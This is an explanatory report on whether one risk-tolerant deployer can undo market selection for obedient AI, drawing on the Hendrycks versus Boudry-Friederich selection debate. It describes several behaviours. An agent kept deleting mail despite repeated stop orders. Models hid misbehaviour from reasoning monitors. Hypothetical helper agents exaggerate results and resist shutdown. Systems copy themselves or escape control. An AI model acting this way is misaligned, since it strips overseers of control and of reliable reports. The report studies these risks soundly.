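# Whether one risk-tolerant AI deployer is enough to defeat market selection for obedience

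## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Companies, governments and private individuals now hand work to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as placing orders or writing software, with little prompting. Most of these customers want an agent that follows instructions and stops when asked. Many people conclude that competition between AI developers will produce obedient AI, since disobedient AI won't sell. The question is whether that conclusion still holds if a few customers, or even one, want something different.

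Suppose a hundred firms buy the same purchasing agent from the same developer. Ninety-nine of them cap what the agent can spend in a day and have a manager approve every contract. The hundredth removes both controls. Its agent can close a deal overnight while the other firms' agents wait for approval, but it can also empty the company's account. The firms differ only in these settings and in how much risk the people who chose them will accept. The question is whether the hundredth firm is enough to defeat market selection for obedience.

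The question arises from a dispute about what competition rewards. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition works on AI much as natural selection works on animals, and will favour selfish, power-seeking systems. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is more like the breeding of dogs and cattle, in which people select for docility. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the stronger claim that buyers reward usefulness, which pushes AI towards submissiveness and even sycophancy, and that nothing in the process would instil a wish to dominate. The objection at issue here is that although most buyers want obedience, some do not. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes one version from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who argue that even if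 AI companies select for docility, adversaries will select for offensive capability, and markets can favour speed over safety.

### Deployers, obedience, restraint and market selection

A *deployer* is the person, firm, state body or criminal group that puts an AI system to work and chooses its goals, permissions and oversight. Often the deployer did not train the system. Article 3 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act makes nearly the same distinction between a "provider", who develops a system and markets it or puts it into service, and a "deployer", who uses one under their own authority. The Act exempts personal, non-professional use, but this report includes it because a hobbyist can run an agent as recklessly as any company.

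*Obedience* is a system's disposition to do what its deployer tells it, including to stop. *Restraint* means limits on what the system will do, or has permission to do, regardless of who gives the order. Restraint sometimes requires disobedience, as when a model refuses to help design a bioweapon however senior the person asking. A model that will do anything for whoever is operating it is perfectly obedient but has no restraint.

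Restraint can come from a model's training, from the software around it (spending caps, blocked tools) or from an office routine, such as a manager's sign-off. The hundredth firm dropped the spending cap and the sign-off but left the training alone. That is enough to make its agent a *less restrained system*, meaning one that runs with weaker limits or less human oversight than most deployers accepted at the start. The baseline has to stay fixed because, if it moved with current practice and every firm eventually dropped the sign-off, these systems would no longer count as less restrained once they had taken over.

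*Market selection* is the process through which developers fund, copy and improve the systems that buyers prefer, and drop the others. The economist Tyler Cowen describes this process from the customer's side in Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*. A customer who likes one OpenAI model buys the next. The money helps the company produce more of what sold, and the choice may sway other customers. Selection can also happen faster and without a developer, since a rival who admires the hundredth firm's results can copy its settings in an afternoon.

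### An obedient system with a reckless master

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed its record of the conversation to save space, and the condensed version left out her instruction. A screenshot reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog (2026) shows Yue ordering the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept issuing commands to delete mail. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she had to shut it down from the computer that hosted it.

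Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. Suspected state-sponsored groups, extortionists, commercial spyware vendors and others used the company's model, Claude, in operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In many of the cyber operations, the AI carried out or coordinated much of the work itself, while people set the targets and reviewed what it had taken. The AI did what its operators wanted, but it broke Anthropic's rules and harmed third parties.

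Yue's agent failed its deployer, while the extortionists' agent did what its deployer wanted and harmed other people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, similarly distinguishes *misuse*, where the user is the adversary, from *misalignment*, where the AI is the adversary because it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It also has a category for *mistakes*, where the AI doesn't know that it is causing harm. What Yue's agent did after losing her instruction probably belongs there, at least until she first ordered it to stop.

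Google DeepMind defines misuse by what the developer intended, whereas this question concerns obedience to the deployer. The two standards differ in one important case, when a government trains its own model and orders it to do harm. This isn't misuse under Google DeepMind's definition, because the developer is getting exactly what it wants, but it is about the purest possible example of an obedient system with a reckless deployer.

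The difference matters for an argument about markets because selection for obedience bears mainly on failures like Yue's. A customer whose agent ignores the word "stop" will shop elsewhere, and a developer who hears about it has good reason to fix the fault. This pressure depends on customers noticing the fault. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects few people to deliberately deploy systems that are visibly useless or unruly. He worries about agents that perform well in every test and then misbehave in a situation nobody tried.

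The extortionist is also a customer who wants an agent that follows orders, so criminal demand adds to the selection for obedience. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue more generally in *Misalignment or misuse?* that catastrophic misuse of future AI that outperforms people at intellectual work depends on the AI reliably doing what its operators want, because nobody can carry out a deliberate plan with a system they cannot steer. Cowen thinks armed forces prize obedience to an extreme degree, and that the danger there comes from "evil humans, or deeply mistaken humans" rather than from the models.

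Markets could still help a little with the extortionist. If most paying customers also like agents with firm limits, developers may train those limits into the models that criminals end up using. But that would be selection for restraint rather than obedience, and it needs a separate argument, because customers who want an agent to obey *them* may not care what it would do for somebody else.

### Three claims about the hundredth firm

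"One reckless deployer is enough" can mean at least three things. The weakest is the *presence claim*, that somebody will deploy at least one less restrained system. This is true only if deployers differ in how much risk they accept and at least one of the more risk-tolerant ones can get a system and loosen its restraints.

If the deployers decide independently, the arithmetic favours the claim. Let each of *n* deployers have a probability *p* of dropping supervision. The probability that at least one does so is

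1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a hundred firms and a one per cent chance each, that comes to about 63 per cent. With a thousand firms it is above 99.99 per cent. Carlsmith reasons the same way about misaligned systems, arguing that the more capable actors there are, the more likely it is that some are careless, even if many are not. But the calculation assumes that the firms act independently. If all hundred rent the agent from one developer, and that developer enforces the spending cap on its own servers, the firms' own preferences hardly matter and the probability could fall close to zero.

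The *harm claim* is that one such deployment can cause catastrophic harm without winning the market. "Catastrophic" here means at least what Shah and colleagues call severe harm, which covers incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". An emptied inbox or a bankrupt company doesn't qualify. To cause harm on that scale, the system must be capable enough and have access to something it can damage, and the people and machines defending against it must fail to stop it in time.

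None of that follows from the mere presence of a less restrained system. The hundredth firm's agent might sign terrible contracts and soon bankrupt the firm, harming only its shareholders and a few suppliers. Carlsmith also separates these questions. He first asks whether anyone will deploy a dangerous system, then whether people will notice and stop it, a stage he calls "correction".

The word "can" also makes the harm claim literally true even if the chance of disaster is one in a billion. Anyone who wants to draw a practical conclusion from the claim therefore needs to estimate how likely the disaster is, and over how many deployments.

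The *spread claim* is that less restrained systems will grow from a small share until they displace the obedient ones. It contradicts market selection for obedience most directly, and it depends on the most conditions. Running a less restrained system has to bring some advantage, whether in money, speed or military success. The advantage has to last as these systems become common, and it has to lead to more of them, either because the reckless deployer expands or because others copy that deployer.

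In a toy calculation where the hundredth firm starts with one agent against ninety-nine, the outcome depends heavily on the size of its advantage. If its kind of agent multiplies at the same rate as the others, its share stays at one per cent. If it multiplies ten per cent faster each year, it needs about 48 years to reach half the market. If it multiplies twice as fast, it needs less than seven. One bad accident or a new liability law could turn the advantage into a disadvantage at any point.

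The hundredth firm's agent could cause a catastrophe without other firms copying that firm. The firm would probably not survive, and the other ninety-nine might well hire a second manager. Firms could also drop their approval steps one at a time, each saving a little money, without any catastrophe occurring.

The spread claim has another gap, which is that an unrestrained agent may still be obedient. If all hundred firms removed their caps and managers and every agent still stopped when asked, the market would have eliminated restraint while still selecting for obedience. For looser systems to displace *obedient* ones, the loosening must also erode the deployer's ability to stop them, perhaps because nobody is watching any more or because the systems have begun to copy themselves.

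Anyone answering the question therefore has to specify which claim they are addressing. Proof that a criminal gang will run an unrestrained agent next year would establish presence. It would not show that the gang can do more than steal, or how banks will run their own agents.

### Kinds of risk-tolerant deployer

A *risk-tolerant deployer* accepts a chance of serious harm that most others would refuse. People do this for quite different reasons, and a taste for gambling is only one of them.

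Some deployers are mistaken. They have tested the agent on the equivalent of a small inbox and believe it is safe. Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) classifies the ways humanity might release an AI technology that it could not survive. There may be no single team responsible, or the responsible team may fail to see how powerful the technology is, fail to see that it is misaligned, lose control of the release, or release it voluntarily. Only voluntary release, where the team already recognises the danger, involves a knowing gamble. Mistaken deployers also cause what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, in which the most over-optimistic person decides for everyone because anyone can act alone.

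Other deployers are desperate. A company three weeks from insolvency, or an army losing a war, is comparing a risky agent with near-certain failure, so the agent looks better to it than to a secure rival. Carlsmith thinks that in a military conflict, or under especially bad competition, some actors may knowingly accept a real risk of their own death or permanent loss of power.

A deployer can also be shielded from the losses it causes. His analogy is carbon emissions, where the emitter keeps the profit and the damage falls mostly on other people. The hundredth firm is partly in this position if it has limited liability, because creditors and strangers bear any losses beyond what the company owns. A deployer in a country with weak regulation and no working liability law is even better shielded.

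The prospect of harming others doesn't deter malicious deployers, because harm is either their goal or their way of getting paid. They range from extortionists, who need their victims solvent enough to pay, to people who want mass death.

States can be any of these things. A government can misjudge a system, panic in a war or push the costs onto foreigners. States deserve separate treatment because they can spend heavily, act in secret, exempt themselves from their own laws and, in some cases, train models without a company's permission.

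These differences matter because each kind of deployer calls for a different remedy. Good evidence may change a mistaken deployer's mind, and the threat of a lawsuit may discipline a shielded one, but an extortion gang will ignore both. The kinds of deployer also bear differently on the three claims. Someone who wants to cause mass death could make the harm claim true while losing money, and competitors would have no reason to copy them. But if a desperate company gambles on an unsupervised agent and succeeds, its competitors have a reason to try the same thing.

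## The case that buyers and armed forces select for obedient AI

When a competitor copies the hundredth firm, someone at the competitor has looked at the results and decided to do the same. The case for expecting obedient AI rests on people making decisions like this at every stage of a system's life. Boudry and Friederich (2024) make this case most fully, in their reply to Hendrycks.

### Natural selection with somebody choosing

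In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit those differences. When a population meets all three, natural selection takes place, whether the individuals are finches or computer programs.

AI models meet the conditions quite easily. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a whole trained model as the individual. Developers produce its offspring by training it further, by building a new generation on the same design, or by distillation, which means training a new model on an old one's outputs. The offspring inherit much of the parent's structure, with changes, and developers continue some lines and abandon others. Boudry and Friederich accept all this but deny that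 selfishness follows.

Lewontin's conditions require that some individuals out-reproduce others, but the reason can be anything. In the wild, an animal that hoards food and flees danger will usually leave more young than one that doesn't, so selection tends to favour self-preservation. Dog breeding meets all three conditions just as fully, but breeders mate the friendly dogs and put down those that bite children, so it has mostly produced meek animals.

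On this reading, Hendrycks's argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. The premise that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions needs only a broad sense that includes dog breeding, but the conclusion that AI will become selfish needs a narrower sense in which nobody chooses which traits to favor. Hendrycks sets the distinction aside on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think it largely determines which traits spread.

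The case also uses a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" according to features such as how faithfully individuals copy themselves, whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Many populations are only partly Darwinian. Empires grow or shrink according to their strength, but they have no offspring in any clear sense. Most computer viruses spread at different rates but never mutate.

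Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension for AI is how far intelligent agents direct the process. An engineer can direct it by designing the variants or by choosing which ones to keep. Choosing has more effect, since a breeder who waits for random mutations can still get the animal they want.

They also argue that AI companies borrow so freely from one another that lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction". This argument is weaker because bacteria, as the two philosophers acknowledge, pass genes between unrelated lineages all the time, yet they evolve very quickly. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks describes similar borrowing as a shortcut, since an AI system could find and incorporate useful code without waiting for the right mutation. Traits can still spread through borrowing, even if it makes a family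 tree hard to draw. The case that selection favors obedience therefore depends on who does the choosing, and the tangled lineages add little support.

Biologists usually call an animal *domesticated* when people control its reproduction, and *feral* when it has escaped and breeds freely. Controlling an AI system's reproduction means deciding whether to develop, copy, release or retire it. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 copied itself and competed with other models in the wild. AI would go feral if systems began copying themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and evolution could take over if the copies also varied. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be a grave danger.

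They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Some people breed dogs for aggression, and an American Bully XL may attack its owner. An army could control all copying of its autonomous weapons and select the most lethal, which would give it a fully domesticated population of killing machines. Predicting obedience therefore requires an assumption about what the breeders want, as well as human control of reproduction.

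### What the breeders want

That premise is easiest to support for consumer products. In a 2025 essay for general readers, Boudry points out that when a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife, its maker rushes to retrain it. Developers also deliberately train models to be controllable. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues built a set of realistic situations for measuring and training traits such as truthfulness, awareness of risk and corrigibility. Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. They then trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for behaving in preferred ways and closely resembles breeding animals for docility.

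Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution in March 2026 that customers seldom reward traits that hurt them. He contrasts the AI market with the choice of a mate. A preference for "cads" can spread even if it harms the women who have it, because their sons may also be cads and father many children. Cowen sees no equivalent benefit for a customer who buys a model that serves them badly. The customer gains nothing through the model's descendants and will probably buy something else next time. He thinks the market rewards usefulness and sycophancy instead.

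Armed forces are a harder case because some of them want systems that kill, but they too prize obedience. Boudry argues that even hostile states do, since Russia or China might well want a robot that kills any target they name, but not one that kills its makers when they get in its way. Cowen suggests growing the consumer sector as a fairly benevolent counterweight in case military models still turn out to be the biggest risk.

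A bank, a novelist, an extortion gang and a tank regiment would disagree sharply about how restrained an AI agent should be, but each would want the agent to obey them. So even if many buyers were reckless, they would create demand only for AI that obeys them.

Sycophancy complicates this case slightly, because selection for submissive behaviour can weaken the oversight that obedience is supposed to support. Customers reward what pleases them when they choose a product, which may differ from what serves them later. An AI purchasing agent that always tells the manager the contract looks excellent is pleasant to work with, but it makes the manager's approval nearly useless as a check.

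### Airlines and reactors

Boudry and Friederich cite two dangerous technologies that became safer while companies and states competed over them. They use these examples to answer the objection that fierce competition may override buyers' wishes by giving every company a reason to cut corners.

Airlines compete partly on safety. They publish their safety records, investigate accidents thoroughly and try to persuade passengers that they take safety seriously. An airline that fails at this can go out of business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the settlements that followed contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Better engineering and national and international regulation also helped make flying safer.

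Nuclear safety standards rose over the decades, although early critics had predicted that rival operators would build cheap reactors quickly and neglect safety. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting the accidents. Some analysts think the rules have become too strict.

Nuclear power is the weaker of the two examples. A household buying electricity rarely knows which reactor produced it and can't reject the one with the worse safety record. In his 2025 essay, Boudry himself says that, apart from the technology's intrinsic safety, public fear of radiation is the main reason nuclear power has kept getting safer. That is evidence of what political pressure and regulation can do, but only weak evidence that customers select for safety.

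Aviation is a closer comparison, but passengers have an unusually strong reason to care about safety because their own lives are at risk. A company that buys an AI agent may suffer little when the agent harms a stranger. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition needn't erode safety, provided that consumer preferences, regulation and liability law set the selection pressures. When a deployer is shielded, at least liability law has failed to do this.

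Boudry and Friederich name two further differences between AI and these older technologies. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on known ways for a reactor to fail, such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI has so many uses that nobody can list all its failures in advance. AI is also opaque, because engineers can't fully explain why a model behaves as it does. Boudry and Friederich grant that both differences make AI harder to keep safe, but deny that either would make selection favour selfishness. They argue that a wide range of uses brings many testers and regulators, who each reject behaviour they dislike. As for opacity, farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

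Their own example shows how opacity can cause harm. Potato breeders have sometimes reactivated a dormant gene and produced a poisonous crop. They had complete control over how the plants reproduced and selected for exactly what they wanted, but the plants also became toxic, which the breeders had not selected for.

### Other people's selection, after the developer has finished

So far the argument has treated the developer and its customers as a single breeder. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. In their "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in their "ecosystem" scenario selection arises in an open environment without such control. They doubt that today's AI industry fits the breeder scenario as well as Boudry and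 Friederich suppose.

Müller and colleagues object, in passages that Boudry quotes, that selection continues after a model leaves its developer, which makes the process look "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public. Hobbyists and competitors each keep the versions they like, and a social media platform may favour versions that hold people's attention or evade filters. Adversaries make their own choices too. These later stages of selection can bring "selfish" traits back.

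Boudry replies that selection by many independent breeders is still breeding. A version of this reply ran in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. Nobody centrally planned the breeding of medieval crops or most dogs. Thousands of farmers and owners made their own choices, often without thinking about heredity, and the crops and dogs stayed domesticated. An attacker who tunes a model for hacking is likewise choosing traits that the attacker values. The model may do great damage, as cigarettes do, but the damage comes from human intentions. Boudry adds that variety should make AI less likely to converge on a single dangerous type, just as different breeders' tastes produced both the poodle and the greyhound.

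Boudry is right that a model tuned for hacking is still domesticated and may be perfectly obedient. Müller and colleagues have shown that selection for *restraint* can break down once a model is public. That is a serious problem, but a different one from AI that pursues its own ends.

The claim about variety is weaker. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyses 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and publish modified versions. Nobody coordinates these developers, and they have many different purposes, yet their models drift in common directions over successive generations. Models that handled several languages give way to English-only ones, licences become more permissive, and documentation gets shorter and relies more on templates. This shows that thousands of independent developers can push a population of models in the same direction.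 It doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous, because none of these traits is obedience or restraint.

Restraint could plausibly drift in the same way. A novelist may be annoyed when a model won't write a murder scene, a security researcher when it won't examine a virus, and a fraudster when it won't draft a fake invoice. Each has a reason to prefer a version that refuses less, so their different aims wouldn't cancel out the pressure against restraint. If this guess is right, variety among buyers protects obedience, which all of them want, but doesn't protect restraint.

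The comparison with dogs also assumes that different breeders keep separate animals, but customers of a large AI company mostly share one model, which has to handle everyone's tasks. The toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that variety can then have the opposite effect from the one Boudry expects. In the toy model, a system can score well in training by acquiring habits that suit particular tasks, or by reasoning about what will earn reward and doing that. Suppose training rotates evenly through fifty tasks. A habit that suits only one task helps one time in fifty, whereas reasoning about reward can help every time. With enough variety, reward-seeking wins in the toy model even when it starts out very rare.

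That result concerns training one system in an idealised setting, so it can't establish what a market of many buyers will produce. But it does show that Boudry's argument needs each breeder to have a separate line, so that variety prevents convergence. If all the breeders share one animal, variety may favour whatever trait works everywhere, and playing to the judges is one such trait.

The two sides also disagree about how much people must do to count as breeders. Tierra, a digital world, is a clear case of the ecosystem scenario. Small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time in a sealed environment, and over many generations they have produced parasites and arms races. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, tests that version on programming problems and uses the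 results to decide which agents produce more variants. Müller and colleagues see it as moving towards an ecosystem, while Boudry considers it domesticated because people chose the tests.

Boudry has shifted the definition slightly here. He and Friederich defined domestication by control of reproduction, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine people control only the standard for selection, and a program applies it. Dog breeders both set the standard and chose which dogs to breed. A fixed, well-chosen standard may give people enough control when the task is fixing software bugs, because a test can show whether the program works. It gives them less control when the machine can raise its score without doing what the test's author intended.

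### Judging an animal by its behaviour

Müller and colleagues have another objection, which would apply even if every AI system had a single careful breeder. They argue that animal breeders selected for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which did not affect whether people could control the animal. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people stay in control largely because they are cleverer than what they breed. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, warns that selecting for intelligence will make AI systems more able, and more likely, to deceive people and escape.

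The contrast with animals is overstated. Dog breeders selected heavily for temperament, and even according to the same press release, thousands of years of breeding made domesticated species more controllable. AI developers likewise select for both intelligence and control, as the OpenAI training study illustrates. Müller and colleagues need to show that ability grows faster than control.

Boudry answers them with chess computers, which have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence automatically brings a wish to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves. In their paper, he and Friederich likewise describe a chess program's goal as narrow and short-sighted and say that the program has no conception of what it is. They also report that developers are widely expected to build systems that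 do understand their own situation, because such systems will be more powerful. The dispute is about agents that know they are being tested and can act on the wider world, and we can learn little about them from chess computers.

In July 2026 PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's criticism with a short reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", the biological term for an organism's observable traits and behaviour, as opposed to its genes. Developers can watch what a model does but can't tell from its internals what it would do in every other situation, so rare, catastrophic failures are hard to rule out. Müller and colleagues add that useful systems tend to be less controllable, which makes the problem worse.

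Some arithmetic shows how little a clean test record can prove. Suppose a model fails disastrously on some fraction *q* of its tasks, independently each time. The chance that it passes *N* tests without a failure is

(1 − *q*)ᴺ

A model with failure rate *q* has about a five per cent chance of passing all *N* tests when *q* is about 3/*N*. A model that has passed 100,000 tests could therefore have a failure rate as high as about three in 100,000, at 95 per cent confidence. If customers then give it a billion tasks, it could fail about 30,000 times. Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble the real work and that the model behaves the same way in both.

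In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that developers will probably have to select AI systems by their observable traits, and that this carries some risk. But he replies that all breeding worked this way until recently. Breeders selected dogs for millennia without knowing how genes or embryos worked.

Dog breeding shows that people can produce tame animals without understanding them. It is less reassuring about rare failures, because dogs fail one at a time. If one dog in 100,000 attacks without warning, the others are unaffected, and breeders can learn from the attack. A company may run millions of copies of the same model at once, all with the same flaw, so several customers could trigger it on the same day. Unlike a dog, a model may also know what it is being selected for.

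An AI system that knew it was being tested could pretend to be docile until the testing ended. Boudry and Friederich call this argument nearly circular, since a system that hides its selfishness in order to survive must already be selfish, and selection was supposed to explain where the selfishness came from. This seems right as a reply to Hendrycks. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to out-reproduce honest ones over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against them. *What Does AI Want?* goes further, arguing that current models don't deceive in the biological sense at all. A moth whose wings mimic something else benefits because the genes for the pattern spread. A chatbot gains nothing comparable by saying something false, and Boudry thinks it is imitating the deceptive people in its training data.

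The origin of the behaviour is secondary for a deployer, though. If a purchasing agent conceals a bad contract, the firm loses money whether the agent was protecting its descendants or imitating a dishonest clerk. If the firm doesn't detect the concealment, it will keep using the agent, because buyers can select only for obedience they can observe.

### The hundredth firm as a breeder

The argument that buyers select for obedient AI holds up well against the claim that disobedient AI would spread from one risk-tolerant firm. Managers at that firm, and at any rival that adopts its settings, still decide how many copies of the agent to run and whether to replace them. They will all drop an agent that ignores orders, so reckless buying alone gives disobedient systems no way to displace obedient ones.

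That holds only while the firms keep control of reproduction, and a firm can give up that control for ordinary business reasons. Suppose the hundredth firm lets its purchasing agent create helper agents, rent servers for them, rewrite their instructions, and keep the helpers that report the highest savings. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a second commentary in PNAS, propose checking a system for five properties:

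- it can create new instances of itself on its own;
- instructions, memories or tools persist from one version to the next;
- something introduces variation, such as the system rewriting its own code;
- some pressure decides which versions last, and market performance counts;
- it has access to an outside environment, such as a web browser or cloud servers.

The hundredth firm's agent now has all five. Nothing has escaped, and the managers may be delighted with the savings. But the helpers survive by *reporting* savings, so one that exaggerates will outlast an honest one, and so will one that makes itself awkward to shut down. Boudry could say that people still set the goal, as he does of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but that wouldn't prevent this selection. The firm has created a population that stays on its systems and chooses its own breeding partners. One risk-tolerant deployer is enough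 to start such a population, but to take over the market, that population would have to grow faster than the supervised agents around it. The breeding argument doesn't show whether it would.

Rana and Singh want regulators to forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision, and to require shutdown tests before release. In its press release, Szathmáry's institute calls for centralised human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". Boudry distrusts general appeals to precaution, because refusing a technology can also cause deaths, but he too supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. All these measures are meant to keep AI domesticated, and a single deployer can breach them.

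Boudry doesn't expect every deployer to comply. He and Friederich wrote in 2024 that they couldn't rule out a rogue actor deliberately staging a Darwinian contest. Their example, from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, is a walled park where robots fight for control of a factory and the winners build more of their kind. By 2026 Boudry thought it plausible that AI reproducing in the wild was "bound to happen at some point", through accident or malice. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in a host computer to do so. They say this isn't evolution yet but opens the way to it. The presence claim requires far less than AI reproducing in the wild, and neither side disputes it.

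The breeding argument is weakest against the harm claim, because selection determines which types become common, and a catastrophe may need only one system. An airline with terrible maintenance will lose its passengers to safer rivals, but perhaps only after a crash. Boudry and Friederich leave aside catastrophes that involve no gradual build-up of selfishness, and remark that it would be small consolation to the victims that natural selection wasn't to blame. Boudry later argued, more optimistically, that docile AI will hunt down feral AI, much as antivirus software contains computer viruses. Müller and colleagues expect imperfect eradication to breed hardier strains, as antibiotics do. A market that selects for obedience would supply many docile systems, but it can't guarantee that they would stop a feral one in time.

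## The case that less restrained AI outcompetes the rest

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the main and boldest argument that loosely supervised agents would outgrow supervised ones. Hendrycks argues that competition pushes companies and governments to give AI agents more freedom, that the freest agents will become the most influential, and that these agents will tend to be selfish.

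### Why weaker limits might win

Firms customise their agents by giving them goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and side-constraints, which limit how the agent may pursue the goal. A careful firm tells its agent not to break the law, while a less responsible firm tells its agent not to get *caught* breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. It may not do so often, but each profitable secret breach earns its owner money that the careful firm forgoes. Rivals then either adopt similar settings or lose business.

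This argument rests on the fact that choosing the best item from a long list can't leave you worse off than choosing from a shorter version of the same list, provided you judge the items correctly.

One objection is that extra options are worth little where getting caught is costly. Suppose the hundredth firm's purchasing agent could save $1 million by reading a supplier's confidential prices, with a five per cent chance of discovery. If the penalty is $10 million, the expected cost is $500,000 and the theft pays. If the penalty is $30 million, the expected cost is $1.5 million, and a sensible agent leaves the prices alone, just as the law-abiding agent does. Hendrycks allows for this in one version of his weak constraint, under which the agent risks getting caught only if the fines don't exceed the profits. Heavy penalties can therefore remove the looser agent's advantage, but on his account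 they can't leave it worse off than the law-abiding agent.

A less restrained agent can lose its firm money if it misjudges the odds of discovery. An agent that puts those odds at one per cent will expect a cost of only $300,000, steal the prices, and lose its firm half a million dollars on average. A flat ban would have prevented that loss. Suppliers may also refuse to deal with an agent they suspect of cheating. Less restrained agents therefore have the greatest advantage where breaches are hard to detect, the deployer won't bear the full cost, and the agent judges both accurately.

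Raising the penalty may not fix this either. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, build a mathematical model of competing AI systems whose growth depends partly on people. They find that when people can't judge behaviour accurately, very strong penalties can favour systems that hide what they do or evade control, rather than systems that improve their behaviour. They cite an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

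Hendrycks expects oversight to weaken along with the constraints, even if nobody wants a disobedient agent. In his scenario, people check an agent's work carefully at first, then drop the checks to save time after months or years in which it needs no correction. They also give it vaguer goals, a bank account, control over other agents and perhaps the power to hire and fire.

To explain how unrestrained agents could become agents that nobody can stop, Hendrycks compares two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so tightly built into a firm's daily operations that switching it off would be painful. The firm is more likely to switch off the first, so the second kind persists. This is plausible even without any scheming, since companies already keep old software running when replacing it would be too disruptive. Hendrycks also expects some agents to persuade their owners that an easily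 reached off-switch makes the system less reliable, which is more speculative.

Boudry and Friederich would answer that people are still doing the selecting. Hendrycks thinks those people have less choice than they appear to have, because managers must pick whatever keeps their firms competitive. In his starkest example, a hypothetical war, leaders estimate that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a ten per cent chance of losing control of them, but that holding back while the enemy doesn't means certain defeat. They might rationally accept the gamble, even though they would prefer weapons they could control.

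This is why he concludes that making only some AI systems safe is not enough. A developer can build a perfectly safe agent and protect everyone who uses it, but if safe agents grow more slowly than the rest, their share of the market will shrink however well they behave. His conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that safe agents do grow more slowly.

### Selfish genes and selfish conduct

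In his slides on the argument, Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly, as behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. He counts an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless as selfish, even if it doesn't know what a human is. A later restatement, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), also counts AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems which happen to be harder to understand. Both AIs could be doing exactly what their deployers asked, so an economy could be full of AI that is selfish in this sense and still obedient.

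A commenter called EJT raised a related problem under *AI and Evolution* (2023), a forum post containing the paper's summary. EJT distinguishes evolutionary selfishness, which is behaviour that helps its bearer to spread, from selfishness as a lack of real concern for others. A parent who loves and feeds a child is selfish only in the evolutionary sense, because the child carries the parent's genes. A babysitter who works long hours for a stranger's family purely for the money, and has fewer children as a result, has no real concern for the family but is not selfish in the evolutionary sense.

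If people keep and copy the AI systems that seem to care about them, AI systems would spread by caring, as dogs have by being friendly. EJT is right about this, so we can't conclude that AI will become selfish just because it evolves. Hendrycks needs a further reason to think exploitation spreads better than caring.

One of his two candidates is that a selfish AI could pretend to care. EJT replies that a convincing pretence requires patience, an understanding of its own situation and skill at deception, so people might weed out selfish systems before they acquire all three. This depends on the screening working well. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models systems that design their own successors. In this model, if fooling human evaluators adds to a system's reproductive success on top of its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception.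 Screening that a system can fool may therefore make the problem worse.

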